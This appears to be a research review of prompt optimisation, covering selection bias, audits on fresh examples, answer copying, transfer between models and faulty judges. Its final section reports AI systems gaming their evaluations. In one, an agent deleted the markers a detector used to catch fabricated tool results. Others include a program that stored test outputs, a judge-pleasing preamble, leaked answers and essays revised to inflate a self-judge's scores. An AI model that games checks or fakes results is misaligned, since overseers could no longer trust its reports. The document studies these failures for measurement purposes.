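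ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models solving GSM8K problems, with 40 examples for selection and 120 others to audit each decision. In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a planted harmful instruction, and removing it raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30 to 42 per cent of them brought no improvement in the audit. PACE made only the one useful change. An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of examples did equally well, as expected for such a large effect. When the planted instruction lowered accuracy by only about 18 points, greedy acceptance recovered all 18 and PACE recovered 14.

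The second experiment had no planted improvement, and the task model's answers varied randomly. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the audit classed 72 to 100 per cent of them as false. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted less than one change per run and left accuracy unchanged. The audit classed any change that failed to raise accuracy as false, so not all false changes were harmful. For the 3B model, every change was false, yet accuracy did not fall.

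Hu and Tang tested two further rules. Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the current prompt on the other half. A Bayes threshold uses a pilot run to estimate the average effect of a rewrite, $\mu$, and the spread of effects, $s$. With independent errors, the search should accept a rewrite only if its measured gain exceeds

$$-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

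If the average rewrite makes the prompt 2 points worse and $s$ is 3, the threshold is 8 points when the error is 6, and half a point when the error is 1.5. Greedy acceptance is the special case in which the average rewrite neither helps nor harms.

For each rule, the first column of the table gives the average change in held-out accuracy from one decision, made on a fresh set of 16 examples in a replay of earlier runs. The other columns give the final held-out gains, averaged over the four settings of the pre-registered study.

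| Rule | One decision, 16 fresh examples | Whole run, 16 examples | Whole run, 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| McNemar's test, 5% level | +0.06 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| PACE | +0.02 | not tested | not tested |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.06 | 5.6 | 8.6 |
| Bayes threshold | +0.28 | 5.0 | 8.1 |

Every stricter rule beat greedy acceptance on isolated decisions, but none did on average over whole runs. With 16 examples, the Bayes threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (95 per cent confidence interval −4.3 to 0.1). The study therefore doesn't establish that the threshold does harm, but any average benefit is probably small. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, which was also not a significant difference.

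McNemar's test avoided harmful rewrites by rejecting nearly everything. Over 32 runs with 16 examples, it accepted three rewrites, none of them harmful. Greedy acceptance allowed 69, of which 19 were harmful, but the other 50 included the early rewrites that produced most of the gain on TREC. On that task, the 7B model gained 1.8 points with McNemar's test and 14.0 with greedy acceptance.

Lock-in may also explain why better individual decisions did not produce better runs. The replay drew fresh examples for each decision, so only the acceptance rule could block a bad rewrite. In a whole run on reused examples, the current prompt's lucky score may already act as a threshold, and a second threshold would then mostly block useful changes. Consistent with this, greedy acceptance did damage on Banking77 in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs but not in the pre-registered ones.

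PACE has not been fully tested in their loops, but their exploratory runs included a related betting test that adjusts its stakes. With 64 examples, this test gained 16.0 points on TREC with the 1.5B model, close to the 17.8 from greedy acceptance. With the 7B model, it gained only 5.9, compared with 15.4 from greedy acceptance. On Banking77, it accepted no changes and so avoided greedy acceptance's losses. A strict rule is useful when the current prompt is already good and a bad change would do serious harm, but these results give no reason to expect it to produce a better final prompt.

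### Scoring the result on fresh examples

The overstatement is much easier to correct after the search than to prevent during it. Hu and Tang compared several ways of estimating the real gain after 19 rounds with 16 selection examples. One method shrank each accepted rewrite's lead by the search's own estimate of $h^2$. Another, an audit, scored the starting prompt and the current prompt on examples not used in selection. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors.

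| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on the selection set | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection gain after shrinking | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 16 fresh examples | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 64 fresh examples | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit on 128 fresh examples | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinking requires nothing extra and removes most of the average error, but it corrected too much on TREC, where the first gains were large and real, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K. Shrinking also compares rewrites only with one another, so it does not correct for luck that they all share.

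An audit on 64 fresh examples is unbiased and takes about a tenth as much compute as the search. But a single audit is off by about 6 points, nearly as much as the average real gain in these runs, which was 6.2. It can therefore show that a claimed gain of 25 points is mostly luck, but it can't reliably distinguish a prompt that gained 3 points from one that gained nothing. Hu and Tang estimate that making that distinction would take a few hundred examples. They recommend reporting the held-out gain with its standard error so that readers can see how uncertain it is.

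*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a procedure for estimating how well a tuning method performs, rather than just the one prompt it happened to return. After the search ends, SIREN freezes the shortlist of surviving prompts and scores them on a separate pool of examples. It then makes ten random splits of the pool into halves. In each split, one half determines how much weight each prompt gets, and the other half supplies the scores that SIREN averages with those weights. A bootstrap, which randomly reweights the examples many times, then gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the weights and the scores.

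Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with eleven open models and two tuning methods. They compared each reported score with a reference value computed from 100,000 random splits. Picking the best prompt on the whole pool and scoring it on that same pool gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference on average. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference. The choice of scoring method sometimes changed whether tuning appeared to help at all.

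The comparison favours SIREN because the reference uses SIREN's weighting. Each prompt's weight is proportional to $\exp(\text{score})$, with scores between 0 and 1, so a prompt with 40 per cent accuracy gets only 11 per cent more weight than one with 30 per cent. The reference is therefore close to a plain average of the shortlist, and a good prompt should exceed it.

Another tested method helps to separate the two effects. It picks the best prompt on one half of the pool and scores it on the other, which removes most of the luck but still reports on a single winner. For random search on the mathematics questions, this score was 2.25 points above the reference, while the same-pool score was 3.06 points above it. Most of that apparent bias therefore seems to be a real difference between the best prompt and the blend. For prompts tuned in DSPy on the law questions, the gaps were 0.08 and 1.01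 points, so nearly all of the apparent bias was luck. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes estimation error with differences between reporting rules.

SIREN uses gentle weighting because its guarantee requires weights that change smoothly with the scores, whereas a change to one example can switch the single winner from one prompt to another. In simulations with near-ties, intervals based on a single winner contained the true value as little as 89.8 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 to 96.0 per cent for the smooth version. The guarantee also assumes that the shortlist is fixed and the pool is separate from the search. Under those conditions, SIREN suits researchers who want to compare tuning methods or budgets. A developer who plans to use one particular prompt can score that prompt on the separate pool instead.

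### Reusing the held-out set

Fresh examples stop being fresh once somebody acts on their scores. If a developer audits a prompt, dislikes the result, changes the search and audits again on the same examples, the developer is now using the audit set to select prompts. After enough repetitions, its scores will be inflated too.

The winning prompt's score can be more inflated when earlier scores influence later prompts. If a developer fixes all $k$ prompts in advance, a standard bound limits the largest scoring error on $n$ examples to roughly $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, which grows very slowly with $k$. That bound no longer applies when each prompt depends on the scores before it. Blum and Hardt (2015) note in *The Ladder* that the error can then grow with $\sqrt{k}$ if the developer sees every score.

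Computer scientists have responded by limiting what each test reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) observe in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a short answer can carry little information about the data. Ten yes-or-no answers can send a search down at most 1,024 different paths. The chance of a misleading result on at least one of them is at most 1,024 times the highest chance on any single path, so if that chance is small enough, the total is still small. Their algorithm SparseValidate therefore answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a prompt's accuracy on the held-out set exceeds 80 per cent.

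Another of their algorithms, Thresholdout, compares the average score on the data that guided the search with the average on the held-out set. If the two are close, it reports only that. If they differ, it returns the held-out average with random noise added, so the developer learns that the prompt has overfitted but not exactly how the held-out examples scored. The number of tests it can support grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times it detects overfitting stays within a limit that grows with the square of that size.

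Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where teams submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. It publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. A team therefore learns nothing from small fluctuations. However the team chooses its entries, the error in its best published score is at most of the order of

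$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

In a simulated attempt to exploit the leaderboard, the Ladder's scores became only slightly biased, while those of the competition company Kaggle quickly became inaccurate. The two leaderboards did not differ significantly on real entries from a Kaggle competition, because the teams had hardly overfitted.

These guarantees offer little protection at the sizes common in prompt optimisation. With the formula's constant set to one and 80 candidates, the error could reach 26 points on 256 examples and nearly 8 points even on 10,000. These worst-case limits allow for a searcher who is trying to exploit the scores, so ordinary errors should be far smaller, as they were on Kaggle and in Hu and Tang's runs with 256 examples. GEPA also could not use the Ladder for its selection set without changing how it searches, because it picks parents by their scores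 on individual examples, which the Ladder would hide.

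## Do optimised prompts memorise their examples or learn rules that carry over?

An optimiser model that reads training examples can copy their answers into the prompt. Suppose a customer asks when the shop will refund a recalled kettle, and the feedback gives the correct date, 14 May. The optimiser model might write "The kettle refund date is 14 May", which helps only with questions about that kettle. It could instead write a rule that helps with any recall, such as "Look up the refund date in the recall notice".

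Copying answers from the training examples is a different problem from lucky selection, and a larger selection set does not always solve it. If the selection set covers the same few products as the training examples, the copied answers will raise the score on that set too.

### Keeping topics apart

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) looked for both problems. It used GEPA on an agent that searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. The agent has two prompts, one for an orchestrator that plans and delegates the work and one for a researcher that does the searching. GPT-5.4 was the task model and GPT-5.5 was the optimiser model.

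The metric mostly rewards good citations, but only if the report answers the question correctly:

$$R = G\,(0.25L + 0.30C + 0.30F + 0.15N).$$

$G$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. $L$ is the share of citations whose links work, $C$ the share whose source is relevant, and $F$ the share whose source supports the claim. $N$ scores the citation numbering. LLM judges grade relevance and support and settle borderline answers.

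Several questions can come from the same article, so a random split would put related questions in different sets. Lumer and colleagues instead assigned each topic, with all its questions, to a single set. The training set had 24 questions on 12 topics, the selection set had 24 on 12 other topics, and the held-out set had 500 on 254 others. With this split, an answer copied from a training question is unlikely to help on the other two sets.

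The winning prompt raised the selection score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. The held-out score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). The selection score therefore overstated the gain by 0.123. Of this, 0.093 came from the winning prompt scoring higher on the selection set than on the held-out set, and 0.030 came from the starting prompt scoring lower.

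Lumer and colleagues ran the search three times with different random seeds, and the held-out gain was significant each time.

| Run | Gain on the selection set | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

The prompt GEPA wrote in the first run included clearly general instructions to put the answer first, attach one claim to each citation, check that the cited page supports the claim and cite only pages in the collection. On 200 held-out questions, the average share of supported citations rose from 53 to 62 per cent. Putting the answer first occasionally made the agent commit to a wrong answer where it had previously hedged.

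### Did the copied answers help?

The same prompt also contained long lists of training questions with their answers and source addresses, under headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts". These lists made up nearly half of its 3,611 words, and the first rewrite that GEPA accepted already included one. Scoring on the selection set did not remove the lists because GEPA scores whole prompts, so it keeps useless text if the same rewrite adds useful rules.

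This answer key contained exact answers for six of the 12 training topics. To find out whether it raised the score, Lumer and colleagues tested the starting and winning prompts on the 24 training questions and on 96 new questions about the same topics.

| Questions | Number | Gain over the starting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out topics | 500 | 0.079 |
| Training questions, topics in the key | 12 | 0.089 |
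| Training questions, other topics | 12 | 0.090 |
| New questions, topics in the key | 48 | 0.071 |
| New questions, other training topics | 48 | 0.154 |

The gain was about the same on the training questions whose answers the key contained as on the other training questions. If the key had worked, the gain should have been larger on the questions it contained. Lumer and colleagues conclude that the key earned no reward, even on those questions. They attribute the overstatement to choosing a prompt on a small selection set with a noisy judge.

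The answer key could do little to raise the score, because the agent answered 92 per cent of the training questions correctly with either prompt and the rest of the score depended on citations. Several of the copied answers also differed from the reference answers. A key might raise the score much more on a task where the model usually gets the answer wrong.

The test is also too small to show that the key had no effect. Lumer and colleagues did not score the prompt on the training questions with the key removed, so they could not separate the key's effect from that of the rules. They ran each question only once. If gains vary as much between training questions as between held-out ones, the average gain over 24 questions has a margin of error of about 0.13, so a key that added 0.1 could easily have gone unnoticed.

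The topic split is better evidence that copying did not cause the overstatement. The selection questions came from different articles than the training questions, so the copied answers could hardly have raised the selection score. Luck is therefore the likely cause. In Hu and Tang's experiments, a larger selection set removed most of GEPA's overstatement, which supports this explanation.

There is less evidence that a noisy judge contributed. In a later experiment, Lumer and colleagues graded each output three times and averaged the results, but the overstatement did not shrink. They argue that memorisation would not make the overstatement vary from 0.034 to 0.160 between runs, but each run produced a different prompt, which could have contained a different amount of copied text.

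### Feedback that leads to general rules

That later experiment varied how the metric scored outputs and what information it gave the optimiser model. Lumer and colleagues ran GEPA twice in each of four conditions, then scored all the resulting prompts with the same metric on 120 held-out questions.

| Feedback and scoring | Gain on the selection set | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate comments on each dimension | 0.118 | 0.075 |
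| Separate comments, with a coarse three-level score | 0.150 | 0.079 |
| Separate comments, with each output graded three times | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| A single overall number | 0.040 | −0.021 |

Lumer and colleagues found that feedback given as separate comments improved held-out results however they calculated the score, while feedback given as a single number did not. This makes sense, since a comment that a cited page does not contain the figure in the report can point to a rule about checking pages, unlike a score alone.

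Lumer and colleagues call the separate comments "the causal ingredient", but with only two runs per condition, the size of the effect is very uncertain. One of the single-number runs found no rewrite worth accepting, so the negative average comes from the other run. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a single number gave the optimiser model too little information, but weak evidence that using one makes prompts worse.

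### Removing the key and changing the judge

If the useful rules are simple, a developer might be able to write them without a search. Lumer and colleagues tested this with a "hand-written recipe", the winning prompt with the answer key and two citation examples removed. On 100 held-out questions, the starting prompt scored 0.684, the recipe 0.731 and the full winning prompt 0.767, so the recipe reproduced 57 per cent of the gain.

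This result is uncertain. The confidence interval for the recipe's gain runs from −0.011 to 0.106, which includes zero, and the difference between the recipe and the full prompt is not significant either. The recipe also came from GEPA's prompt, so the test does not show that someone who had not seen that prompt would have thought of the same rules.

All the models in the main experiment came from OpenAI, and judges may favour text from related models. Lumer and colleagues therefore regraded 12 held-out questions with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The gain was 0.129 with Claude and 0.069 with the original judges. Twelve questions are too few to tell whether that difference is reliable, but there was no sign that the improvement depended on OpenAI's judges. One researcher also labelled a small sample of citations without seeing the judges' decisions. Claude and the original judge each agreed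 with the human label 80 per cent of the time on whether a source supported a claim.

### The argument that GEPA finds strategies

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *P2O* that GEPA discovers valid strategies instead of leaking answers. Their method alternates GRPO training with prompt search. In the search, GEPA evolves instructions, called templates, for maths questions that the model nearly always fails. The model answers those questions using a template, and training then makes it more likely to produce the successful answers without one. GEPA's feedback can include correct answers, so the templates could simply repeat them, but Lu and colleagues give four reasons for thinking that they do not.

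Few answers reach the optimiser model. In the reported run, it typically read fewer than 300 of 1,980 hard questions, and copying cannot explain an improvement on questions it never read. However, the published average combines the questions it read with those it did not. With templates, the success rate across all 1,980 questions rose from 47.7 to 53.0 per cent, or about 105 more questions solved. Perfect recall of 300 answers would have been enough to produce that gain.

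Such recall would be difficult, though, because a question would have to be paired with a template that happened to contain its answer. The templates are general, a final set contains only 15 to 25 of them, and the program chooses one without looking at the question's content. Lu and colleagues say that this leaves no way for the templates to supply answers to individual questions. But the task model could still find a question in a list if its template contained one, as Lumer and colleagues' winning prompt did.

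Lu and colleagues also rely on a separate selection set of 300 hard questions. They write that GEPA keeps a rewrite only if it improves results on this set, but their published algorithm admits any rewrite that does better on a small batch of training questions. It then uses the selection set to decide which templates to develop and use. This selection should weed out most templates that contain only copied answers, but not those that mix copied answers with good advice.

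One of their own examples falls between a strategy and an answer. The problem is to find the radius of the smallest sphere that can hold four spheres of radius 1, which is $1 + \sqrt{6}/2$. The template lists "special facts", including that the distance from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to a corner involves the ratio $\sqrt{3/8}$. Multiplying this ratio by the edge length of 2 gives $\sqrt{6}/2$, so the model only has to add 1. The fact is true of every regular tetrahedron, but it is far more specific than advice on how to approach geometry.

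The most persuasive evidence comes from benchmarks that the search did not use. After training with P2O, Qwen3-4B scored 55.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME without any template, compared with 33.8 per cent after GRPO alone. On the 2025 AIME, it led by 11 points. Memorising the answers to a few hundred other problems could not plausibly produce such gains.

However, these scores measure the trained model, not the templates. A template that gave away part of an answer could still lead the model to write sound reasoning, and training on that reasoning could make it better at maths. Lu and colleagues also found that templates with higher scores do not always produce a better trained model. Templates written by a stronger model, Kimi-K2, averaged 24.4 per cent on the selection questions, compared with 16.2 per cent for those written by the original Qwen model. But the model trained with Kimi-K2's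 templates averaged 57.9 per cent on the final benchmarks, compared with 64.2 per cent for the one trained with Qwen's.

For these four reasons, copied answers are unlikely to explain the trained model's improvement, though the templates may still have contained some.

Copying can raise a prompt's score in other systems. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes a search over the guidelines a model follows when writing prompts. Without a constraint, the optimiser found guidelines that enforced the reference answer. The paper's remedy is a cap on a leakage score, which measures the overlap between a prompt and the answer. The score can still miss a prompt that gives away only the conclusion.

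Lumer and colleagues suggest a similar penalty for overlap between a prompt and the training questions. They also point to SkillOpt, which instructs its optimiser model not to include values specific to one task. They did not test either safeguard.

### Moving a prompt to another model

A rule may work on new examples but fail with a different task model. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, took the best prompt for each of seven models and gave it to the other models in a group of eight. On 559 chess puzzles, accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

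A prompt's large gain on one model did not predict gains on others. The prompt optimised for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest gain on its own model but made five of the other seven models worse. The prompt for Jev 1.13, a weak model that picks from a list of legal moves, improved all seven of the other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5 to 17.6 per cent, higher than the 16.3 per cent that DeepSeek averaged with the best optimiser run on DeepSeek itself. Lesort and colleagues chose the prompts by their scores on these same puzzles, so luck probably inflated each prompt's gain on its original model.

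Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found less transfer. They optimised a prompt for each of 11 models on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, then tried each prompt on the other ten. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 per cent. They suggest that a prompt adapted to one model's mistakes does not generally correct another's.

A prompt optimised for one model can sharply lower another model's score. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a study of grammar correction, Qwen3-8B scored 50.7 with the original prompt and 52.3 with one optimised for it. With a prompt optimised for Gemini, it scored only 23.6 because the model missed too many errors. The study chose and compared prompts on the same examples, which favours each model's own prompt, but that bias could not explain such a large drop.

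GEPA's original experiments had a better result. Prompts evolved entirely with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average over six tasks from 53.0 to 62.0. Running GEPA on GPT-4.1 mini itself gave 65.2, so the Qwen3 prompts produced about three quarters of that gain. They also beat the prompts that MIPROv2 had optimised for GPT-4.1 mini, which averaged 58.7. About half of the Qwen3 prompts' gain came from HotpotQA, where advice on what to search for next would help almost any model.

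Most other results fall between these extremes. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped other models too, but by less, and a few did worse than the starting prompt. *APO-DD* (2026) also reports some losses in separating the conversations in a group chat. A developer who changes the task model should therefore score the optimised and starting prompts again before relying on the optimised one.

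Lesort and colleagues also tested whether better puzzle solving led to better chess. Three models played up to ten moves from each of ten positions against Stockfish, a strong chess program, which also measured how much worse each move was than the best available. With the optimised prompts, the average loss per move fell slightly for all three models, but none of the changes was statistically significant. DeepSeek was checkmated in six of 30 games instead of nine, and Qwen3.8-27B in nine instead of 14. The puzzle prompts may have helped a little, but a higher puzzle score was not good evidence of better play.

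## What happens when the metric or the judge is wrong?

A prompt can score just as well on new examples and still make a system worse, because the metric may reward the wrong thing on all of them. A faulty metric also does more damage in a search than in a single evaluation, since each round builds on the prompts that scored best in the previous one.

Suppose a judge scores replies to customers 5 points too high when they open with a formal apology. If a shop uses the judge once to check its current prompt, the score is at most 5 points too high. But in a search, a rewrite that adds the apology and makes the replies 2 points worse looks like a 3-point improvement. The search keeps it, and later rewrites start from the worse prompt.

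Random judging errors mostly cancel out when scores are averaged across emails, but averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias towards one feature. Every rewrite that adds that feature then gains points.

Vansh Wahi's field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes prompt searches that exploited their evaluators' errors while running in production for several months of 2026. Wahi writes that optimisation "does not average out evaluator error, it performs gradient ascent on it". "Gradient ascent" is figurative here, since a prompt search calculates no gradients and can exploit an error only if the optimiser model happens to write a prompt that does so. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, give a reason to expect such prompts. A metric compresses many qualities into one number, so good and bad outputs can get the same score, and the bad ones are often easier to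 produce.

Wahi ran searches on ten test suites. Nine contain contracts and compliance documents, and the tenth contains software projects to be rated for code quality. Most suites have fewer than 20 cases, each pass rate comes from a single run, and all the models belong to one family. The systems are internal, so nobody else can rerun them. The report is therefore good evidence that these failures happen in real use, but weak evidence of how common they are.

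### A judge that rewarded vocabulary

The compliance suites grade each answer on whether it classifies a clause correctly, quotes the right passage, and gives an explanation that agrees with a human reviewer's. An LLM judge grades the explanation. In one search, the optimiser model rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of terms that the judge tended to reward. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent became no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

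The exact figures call for some caution because, unless Wahi pooled several suites, they cover different numbers of cases. No compliance suite has more than 19 cases, so 23.1 per cent of a single suite can only be three of 13, and 80.0 per cent of 13 is not a whole number.

Nearly all of the gain was proxy gap, so neither a larger selection set nor a held-out set graded by the same judge would have revealed the problem. It was visible in a second measure, precision, which the preamble could not raise.

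### Faults in the scoring program

The error can also be in the ordinary code around the judge. In an early prototype, Wahi used a search to improve the code-quality judge's own prompt. The judge rated each software project from 1 to 5, and the search looked for prompts that reduced the average distance between these ratings and a set of reference ratings.

One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. With nothing to grade against, the judge returned prose without ratings. The scoring program found no numbers and silently entered a 3 for every rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the search promoted the broken prompt, which stayed in place until a person noticed.

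When judges are scored by average error, a constant guess can beat a judge that identifies the best project but is too generous. If four projects deserve 2, 3, 3 and 4, a lenient judge might give them 4, 4, 3 and 5, an average error of 1. Giving all four a 3 has an average error of only 0.5, but no longer identifies the best project. *SPLICE* (2026), which also searches for better judge rubrics, instead scores them by how well the judge's ranking matches the human one, and a judge that rates everything the same has no ranking to match.

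Faults in the scoring program can also reject good prompts. One of Wahi's rewrites asked the agent for a list of findings instead of a single structured object. The answers were correct, but the scoring program crashed on the new format. A fault in the metric for quotations was more subtle. It compared the words the agent quoted, $A$, with the words the human reviewer had marked, $B$, and passed the answer if

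$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \geq 0.5.$$

If the reviewer marked 30 words and the agent quoted only the 12 that mattered, the overlap would be 0.4 and the answer would fail. A search using this metric would favour prompts that make the agent quote more than it needs to.

### A wrong label

In the next incident, both the judge and the scoring program worked as intended, but the answer key was wrong. A program that converted human reviewers' comments into labels looked for a particular piece of text in each record. When the text was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even if the reviewer had written that it broke the rules.

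One agreement labelled this way lacked tax clauses that the law required. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge marked the answer wrong because it contradicted the label. The optimiser model then treated the correct answer as an error to fix and deleted the tax compliance rules from the prompt. This change raised the score but removed a useful ability from the agent.

Wahi does not report how many labels were wrong or how much the score changed. If the held-out cases had passed through the same program, they could have contained the same mistake, and the held-out score might have risen too. Only comparing the labels with the reviewers' original comments would have revealed the cause.

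Models can also exploit faulty feedback when generating code. When *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test cases and let them revise their programs, even recent models produced many revisions that did this. Adding such cases to the training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

### Answers and checks within the agent's reach

Some of Wahi's early test runs left stored answers where the agents could reach them, and those runs scored 100 per cent on all six affected suites. In a clean setting, scores on the same suites ranged from 35.3 to 88.9 per cent. The largest suite, with 47 contract cases, scored 68.1 per cent in the clean setting.

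The 31.9-point difference on that suite may overstate the effect of the stored answers, because the clean setting also took away the agents' tools. Wahi mentions four cases that timed out because an agent kept trying to use tools it no longer had. The agents almost certainly used the answers, though, because the perfect score included a case that agents could not pass by honest analysis. If a leak like this let every prompt score 100 per cent, a prompt search could not use the score to choose between them.

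A search that can edit code may interfere with the measurement. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents by having them modify their own programs. One experiment tried to stop agents from inventing tool results, such as a report that tests had passed when none had run. The program added markers whenever a tool actually ran. If those markers appeared in text the model wrote, a detector flagged it as an imitated tool result.

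Each agent attempted three programming tasks and received a score from 0 to 2. After 150 rounds, the best agent that did not cheat had scored 1.67. Another had reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it still made up tool results. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone, so the detector could no longer recognise fake tool results. A search that returned the highest-scoring agent would have chosen this one.

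The agents could not see the checking code in this run. The developers found that exploits were more frequent when agents could see it, so hiding the code appears to help, although it did not prevent this exploit. The experiment is a single run on three tasks, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) documented a search that selected an exploit over an honest attempt. Coding agents built large programs, and the search compared versions by the share of visible tests they passed. On a task to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run, the search produced these two versions.

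| Version | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine compiler | 53% | 43% |
| A program that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests | 97% | 0% |

The search selected the second. Unlike the preamble in the compliance prompt, this exploit worked only on particular examples, so held-out tests exposed it at once.

Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare. More often, agents wrote features that passed their own tests but failed when used together. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and held-out scores as reward hacking, but their held-out tests are harder because they combine several features, so a program written without gaming the tests could also score lower on them. When they added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 for a database task but grew by 25 points for the compiler. Better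 tests help when the agent can pass them without gaming them. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap.

### Revising answers against a judge

A model can exploit a judge by revising an answer in response to the judge's comments, without any change to the model's weights or standing instructions. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied it with 23 college application essays. The same model served as author and judge, and revised each essay five times. Human graders with a background in the humanities scored every version using the same rubric as the judge.

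With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the final round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both sets of scores kept rising. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores were rising by the end.

The conversation history seems to have caused much of the inflation. A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw one essay at a time, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the author and the judge saw different amounts of the history. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the two roles to misread the rubric in the same way. Most prompt searches have the judge grade each output separately, so this cause should matter less there.

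In a study led by Alexander Pan, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement. Simulated readers rated the later tweets as more toxic. The engagement score may have been accurate, but it did not measure toxicity.

A judge can also be too unreliable to guide optimisation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a model convert pictures of tables into web-page code and then revise the result seven times using a judge's comments. A program scored every version from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the correct table, and neither the model nor the judge saw these scores. The table shows how the average score would have changed from the first version under different ways of choosing which version to keep.

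| Version chosen | 476 financial tables | 272 tables from mixed documents |
|---|---|---|
| Last version | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Highest judge score, earliest version if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Highest judge score, latest version if tied | −0.018 | +0.005 |
| Best version according to the correct table | +0.019 | +0.026 |

Better versions existed, but the judge seldom identified them. When two versions differed on the financial tables, it gave them equal scores almost half the time. Kim also simulated a cautious rule that replaced the first version only if a later one scored higher by a set margin. No margin improved the results on both collections.

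Kim concludes that a judge can evaluate outputs well and still be a poor guide for optimisation. It can agree with people across many different outputs without being able to rank two slightly different versions of the same output. A prompt search averages scores over many examples, which reduces the effect of unstable verdicts but does not correct a consistent bias.

On 99 of the financial tables, the average decline was the same when the model received only a general instruction to improve its work, so the judge was not responsible. The instruction itself seems to have led the model to restructure tables that were already correct. The decline was much smaller in later runs, so its size is uncertain.

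### Can a better rubric repair the judge?

The code-quality judge in Wahi's report was too lenient. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that never released the memory it used, which would eventually make it crash. A human expert gave the service 1. The judge also gave a 4 to a project that had real passwords in its code and discarded every error without reporting it, and described the project's error handling as good defensive code. The judge had identified the relevant code but misjudged it, so telling it to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

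Wahi then spent six rounds trying to bring the judge closer to the reference ratings of 54 projects. The percentages in the report correspond to the whole numbers in the second column.

| Change to the judge's prompt | Ratings that matched exactly | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| Stricter definitions of each score | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| Maximum scores for projects with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
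| Step-by-step checks | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| Maximum scores for a second kind of leak | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| Explanation before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Rewording the rubric barely helped. The last change kept the same wording but required the judge to write its explanation before its score. A language model writes one token after another, so the score can depend on the explanation only if the explanation comes first.

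Wahi concludes that constraining the form of the output is more reliable than giving advice about what to value. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The last round matched five more projects than the previous round and three more than the original rubric, but each was run only once. Four unsuccessful rewrites also do not rule out a better rubric.

Other work suggests that changing a judge's prompt can help. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) added 20 human-rated examples to a judge's prompt, and the judge's agreement with people rose from 0.80 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the test had only ten samples. The examples show the judge how people applied the rubric, and they may be easier to follow than a longer description of it.

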